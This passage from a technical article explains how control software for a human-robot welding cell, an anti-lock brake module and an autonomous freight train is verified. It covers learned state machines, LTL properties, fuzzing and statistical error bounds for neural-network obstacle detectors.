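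Qualifying a whole model checker remains difficult. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of work on a software model checker, describes DO-330 qualification as the most significant remaining barrier to using the tool in certification. Each release that changes what the tool can do may have to be qualified again, which is hard to combine with active development.

### Where the model stops matching the workplace

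Even with perfect tools, the probabilities depend on how the model represents people. The synthesis gives equal chances to the choices that the operator and the machines can make. Suppose the operator can approach the welder in two ways, one with a 1% chance of an accident and the other with 5%. The model averages these to 3%, which would satisfy a limit of 4%, but an operator who always takes the riskier way would exceed it. Gleirscher, Plecher and Peleska claim only that random choice preserves the surroundings' behaviour "qualitatively", meaning that everything possible before is still possible. For a stronger guarantee, the model checker could leave the operator's choices open and calculate the worst case for the chosen supervisor. This could rule out some productive supervisors, but the result would no longer depend on the operator's habits.

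The guarantee also applies only while the cell stays within the states the model can reach. After a restart, the supervisor's state must still match its surroundings. If the power fails while the operator is beside the welder and the supervisor restarts with every risk factor inactive, the program may begin in a situation the proof doesn't cover.

Finally, the requirements can be complete only if the list of risk factors is complete, and the group relies on a state-of-the-art hazard analysis for that list. If the analysts overlook a hazard, the tests cannot reveal it, just as they could not reveal the missing second operator in the digital twin.

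## Testing without a reference model, and testing the whole system

The tests described so far compare the code with a state machine generated from the controller behaviour. Hand-written control software often has no such machine, and a synthesised supervisor's machine may contain the same translation error as its code. In 2023, Gleirscher, Huang and Peleska, together with Felix Brüning, Niklas Krafczyk and Robert Sachtleben, published a method that needs no reference model. The engineer states a property that a software module should have, and the tests prove or disprove it. The method still uses a state machine, but an algorithm learns it from the module's responses.

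### Learning a machine from test results

The engineer writes the property in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about the order of events. For the three-state supervisor from the earlier example, one such property is that after "stop" it does not output "stop" again until it has output "resume":

$$\mathsf{G}\,(\textit{stop} \rightarrow \mathsf{X}\,(\neg\textit{stop}\;\mathsf{W}\;\textit{resume}))$$

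X means "from the next step", and W means "until, if that ever happens". The method extends black box checking, which Doron Peled, Moshe Vardi and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced in 1999. It repeats three steps:

1. A learning algorithm runs some tests and builds a small state machine that agrees with all the responses so far.
2. A model checker looks for a way in which this machine could violate the property. If it finds one, the tester runs the same inputs on the code. If the code also violates the property, the search is over. Otherwise the machine was wrong, and the algorithm corrects it.
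3. If the machine has the property, a complete test suite compares it with the code. Any difference leads to another correction. If there is none, the code has the property too.

Suppose the algorithm starts by trying each input of the three-state supervisor once. The input *d* (person detected) produces "stop", and the other two inputs produce nothing. The smallest machine that fits has a single state, in which *d* always produces "stop". The model checker rejects this machine because *dd* would produce "stop" twice. But the real code produces "stop" only once for *dd*, so the algorithm adds a second state for the time after the first "stop".

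The new machine never returns to its first state and therefore has the property. But in this machine *dss* produces "safe mode" twice, whereas the code produces it once. The complete suite reveals the difference, and the algorithm adds a third state. The machine now matches the supervisor's table and has the property, and the code passes every test.

Some properties require that something eventually happens, such as a hazard being mitigated. Only an endless run can violate them, and the model checker describes such a run as a beginning followed by a loop. A test has to end, but *n* repetitions of the loop are enough for code with at most *n* states. By then, the code must have been in the same state at two of the points where a repetition starts or ends, so it can repeat the steps between them forever.

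### What the source code and fuzzing contribute

As with the supervisor's code, the Bremen group relies on access to the source code. Static analysis, which examines a program without running it, gives an upper limit on the number of states and lists the guards and output expressions. The group combines these expressions with the basic statements in the property to sort all possible inputs and outputs into classes.

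The analysis doesn't have to cover everything the program does, which helps with a language as complicated as C++. But it is still harder for hand-written code than for the flat list of branches that YAP generates. For example, a variable that counts to 1,000 can multiply the number of states by a thousand, and if the analysis sets the limit too low, the proof fails.

The number of states also determines the cost. In the worst case, the complete comparison in step 3 grows with

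$$p^{\,n-\ell+1}$$

where *p* is the number of classes, *n* the upper limit on the code's states and *ℓ* the number of states found so far. With 100 classes, this term is 100 if the algorithm has found every state, but a million if two are missing. It therefore pays to find as many states as possible before the first comparison.

The group uses fuzzing for this. A fuzzer generates many partly random inputs and favours variations of those that reached new parts of the code. The learning algorithm then starts with everything observed during fuzzing. The group also replaced the original learning algorithm with a newer one called L#, and the W-Method with a version of the H-Method that generates tests while it runs them, so the rest of the suite isn't needed after an early failure. Throughout, a monitor, which is generated from the property, checks every response and stops the process at the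 first visible violation.

### An experiment with anti-lock brakes

The group tried the method on an anti-lock braking system. They programmed it in C++ from a design published by Bosch, but covered only the front-left wheel. The module has about 700 lines, six floating-point inputs, three outputs and 11 internal states. The number of classes varied by property, up to 784, and calculating them took about 203 seconds.

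For each of four properties, the group made a faulty version of the module that violates that property. On a machine with one processor core and 16 GiB of memory, learning without fuzzing found two of the four faults and ran out of memory on the others. Adding some fuzzing usually reduced the running time drastically, but the best amount varied. 100 rounds were too few for the first property, but for the others they led to the fault faster than most higher numbers of rounds.

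The correct module took much longer, because the algorithm had to learn all 11 states and then finish the comparison. The group allowed 5,000 rounds of fuzzing per property. The first attempt found enough states for two properties, while the other two needed a second and a third attempt with different random choices.

This is encouraging for a module of realistic size, but it is only one module with four planted faults. The tool also did not yet fully implement the model-checking step. Monitoring can find many violations without that step, but proving that there are none requires it. In the three-state example, none of the seven tests produces "resume" twice, so monitoring them would not refute the false claim that the supervisor resumes at most once. A model checker would refute it immediately.

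There is broader evidence that black box checking can be useful for finding faults long before it delivers a proof. Pellen, Rodríguez and their colleagues evaluated it in 2026. Where an algorithm could learn the whole model, checking the intermediate machines exposed violations with 3% of the queries needed when only the finished model was checked. On a demanding set of industrial benchmarks from 2019, the method found 96% of the safety property violations.

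The Bremen work continued with a technical report of March 2024 by the same six people on checking C and C++ modules, listed under the German Research Foundation project *CPOT-SM*. Krafczyk's doctoral thesis, *Complete property-oriented testing* (2024), presents the learning method and a second method for modules that have a reference model. The second method derives tests that find every violation of a chosen property, and it may need fewer tests than checking full equivalence. Both methods still run tests on the actual code.

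### Equivalence or a single property?

The learning method asks for less in advance than the method for synthesised supervisors, and it proves less:

| | Test against a generated reference | Test of a property |
|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | a correct state machine for the module | a property in LTL |
| Read from the code | states and guards | states, guards and output expressions |
| Test suite | complete before the first run | grows during the run |
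| Success proves | the code reacts exactly like the reference | the code has the property |
| Can miss | an error that is also in the reference | a fault that the property doesn't exclude |

The faulty supervisor that returns to the active state after "resume" illustrates the last row. It never outputs "stop" a second time, so it satisfies the formula above. The engineer would have to add another property to expose it, for example that a person detected in the step after "resume" triggers "stop".

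For a synthesised supervisor, equivalence with the reference model is the better goal, because the model already exists and an LTL property of the supervisor alone doesn't establish how likely an accident is.

The learning method could still help with the weakness in YAP's two translations. A successful run produces a machine that is equivalent to the code and doesn't come from YAP. Engineers could replace the controller behaviour in the world model with this machine and recalculate the probabilities. If YAP had swapped "near" and "far" in both translations, the learned machine would contain the swap and the model checker could expose its effect. The group itself plans to use the learned machine as the reference for a second, independent test algorithm, which would provide evidence for tool qualification.

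### From the module to the train

A correct module can still fail in a real machine. The processor may be too slow, a driver may pass on the wrong value, or one controller may misinterpret another's messages. Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems*, therefore make complete module tests the lowest of three levels. The second level is testing the whole system in simulation, and the third is testing on the real vehicle.

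Their example is the controller of an autonomous freight train. It receives the train's position and speed, the point up to which the train may travel, and a signal from an obstacle detector, and it makes the train accelerate, coast or brake. The module that selects among these responses has six distinguishable states and 28 input classes. The H-Method produces about 600 tests, none longer than four steps. The upper limit given earlier for the W-Method would be 870. Eder and colleagues mention safety controllers for robots working with people as another example of a system with many possible input values but only a few outputs.

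One of the four-step tests shows why testers can't run such a suite unchanged on the real train. In the first step, the train is standing far from its destination and has permission to go, so the controller should accelerate. In the second, the train is suddenly moving and within 0.6 metres of the destination, so the controller should brake. In the third, it is standing far away again, and in the fourth it has just started to move. The test ends while the train is accelerating.

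This sequence is easy to run on a software module, because the tester can set every input directly. It is also useful, since a position sensor might report such a jump. But a train can't cover the distance in one processing cycle, so testers on the track would have to falsify the sensor's readings, wait for the train to stop, and then extend its permission to travel. They would learn little about a normal journey, which has to end at the destination.

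The mismatch arises because complete suites reach each state by the shortest route, try every input there and start again. That route often uses transitions that should happen only after a fault, whereas a useful system test follows one long, physically possible course of events. Eder and colleagues conclude that joining module tests together generally doesn't produce such a test.

Two other problems prevent complete testing at this level. Testers can check the hypotheses behind a module's proof in its source code, but wheels, weather and other people's behaviour have no source code to check. Many autonomous systems are also too complex to model comprehensively, so engineers describe them with collections of scenarios and can't be sure that a collection is complete.

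Eder and colleagues replace completeness with a measure of coverage. They derive scenarios from a tree of possible journeys, which combines the controller's transitions with the laws of motion. Experts still have to supply some of the information, such as which sequences occur only after faults and where a sensible test should end. Most of these tests run in simulation, many in parallel. The tests on the real train must then trigger every transition in normal operation, and how thoroughly they do so could depend on how critical the system is.

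This measure is meaningful because the module tests have shown that the software matches its model, so running every normal transition of the model on the train also runs the corresponding parts of the software. Coverage alone would be weak evidence of correct logic, as shown by the supervisor that went back to the wrong state. But the module tests have already excluded such faults, so the system tests only have to find problems in how the software, hardware and surroundings interact. They could still miss a problem that appears only after a particular sequence of transitions or many hours of operation.

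Eder and colleagues propose using a group of software agents to organise the tests. One agent tracks coverage and assigns transitions not yet covered to others, which run journeys and choose each input as they go. The scenario tree can then grow during testing, so there is no need to generate what may be millions of tests beforehand.

The position paper doesn't report a system test campaign, and its proposal depends on changes in certification. Aviation standards always require some tests on the target hardware. To get credit for tests on simulated hardware, developers would need a new version of the standards and evidence that the simulated hardware behaves like the target. The standards also require engineers to trace each test to a requirement, and equivalence with a verified model doesn't satisfy this rule by itself. Eder and colleagues therefore recommend two test suites for each module,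 one for equivalence and one for the individual requirements.

### When the sensor is a neural network

The train controller receives a single value from the obstacle detector: 1 if there is an obstacle and 0 if not. The complete suite proves that the controller responds correctly to either value, but not that the value itself is correct. That is difficult to prove if the detector is a neural network that classifies camera images, because a proof would need a formal definition of which images show an obstacle, and nobody has one. Testers can instead estimate how often the network is wrong.

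The basic calculation is short. Suppose the network misses a fraction *p* of all obstacles. The probability that it misses none of *n* independent test obstacles is

$$(1-p)^n$$

The tester can conclude with 95% confidence that *p* is below some limit if there are no misses in *n* obstacles, where *n* is about 3 divided by the limit. For a limit of one in 10,000, *n* is about 30,000. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) discusses a car that can tolerate one failure in a billion images. Demonstrating that rate in this way would take three billion independent images. The best classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, are wrong on about one image in a hundred, even when allowed five guesses per image.

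In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning, Gleirscher and Huang (2023) look for a better method for the freight train. They analyse the trained network mathematically and divide the possible images into clusters and equivalence classes, much as the guards of a state machine divide its inputs. They then use statistical tests based on these classes to estimate the remaining error probability and calculate an upper confidence limit for it. They argue that tests have to take the network's internal structure into account, because otherwise there is no good reason to believe that the tests have covered all of it.

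*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) describes an approach of this kind for the same application. Plain sampling would need too many images to estimate small error probabilities, so the method approximates the network's classification function. It uses the approximation to find classes of obstacle images that the network recognises, and estimates the probability of a further set of obstacle images that the network mistakes for an empty track. The statistics come from the coupon collector's problem, which concerns the number of random draws needed to complete a collection. With 100 equally common classes, for example, it takes about 520 images on average to see every class. If many more images reveal no new class, a common class is unlikely to be missing, but a rare one still might be.

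The classes show which parts of the network the tests have reached, but they don't remove the statistical limit by themselves. A method that uses fewer images has to rely on assumptions instead, for instance that the calculated classes are accurate and that the test images resemble what trains will encounter.

Combining several detectors is the other way to reduce the number of images. Peleska and colleagues calculate that a combined system can meet the tolerable hazard rate for SIL-3, the second-highest of four safety levels. Railway standards set this rate at less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. If an obstacle blocks the track once in 1,000 hours, the system may miss at most one obstacle in 10,000. If two detectors fail independently and the train brakes when either reports an obstacle, each detector may miss one in 100, and about 300 test obstacles per detector are enough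 to show that it meets this limit. But fog can make two cameras miss the same obstacle, so the calculation depends on evidence that the detectors fail independently.

The group concludes that such trains can be certified today if developers use the newer standards ANSI/UL 4600 and ISO 21448 alongside the established railway standards. The statistics alone cannot support this conclusion, because it also depends on how an authority judges the assumptions behind them.

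The same separation would work for the robot cell. If a camera with a neural network replaced the laser range finder, the complete tests of the supervisor would stay valid as long as the camera reported the same values, "close" and "far". In the world model, engineers could replace the range finder's 5% chance of missing an operator with the upper confidence limit on the camera's chance of doing so, and run the synthesis again. They would also have to model repeated misses carefully, because a network that misses a person in one image will probably miss the same person in the next.
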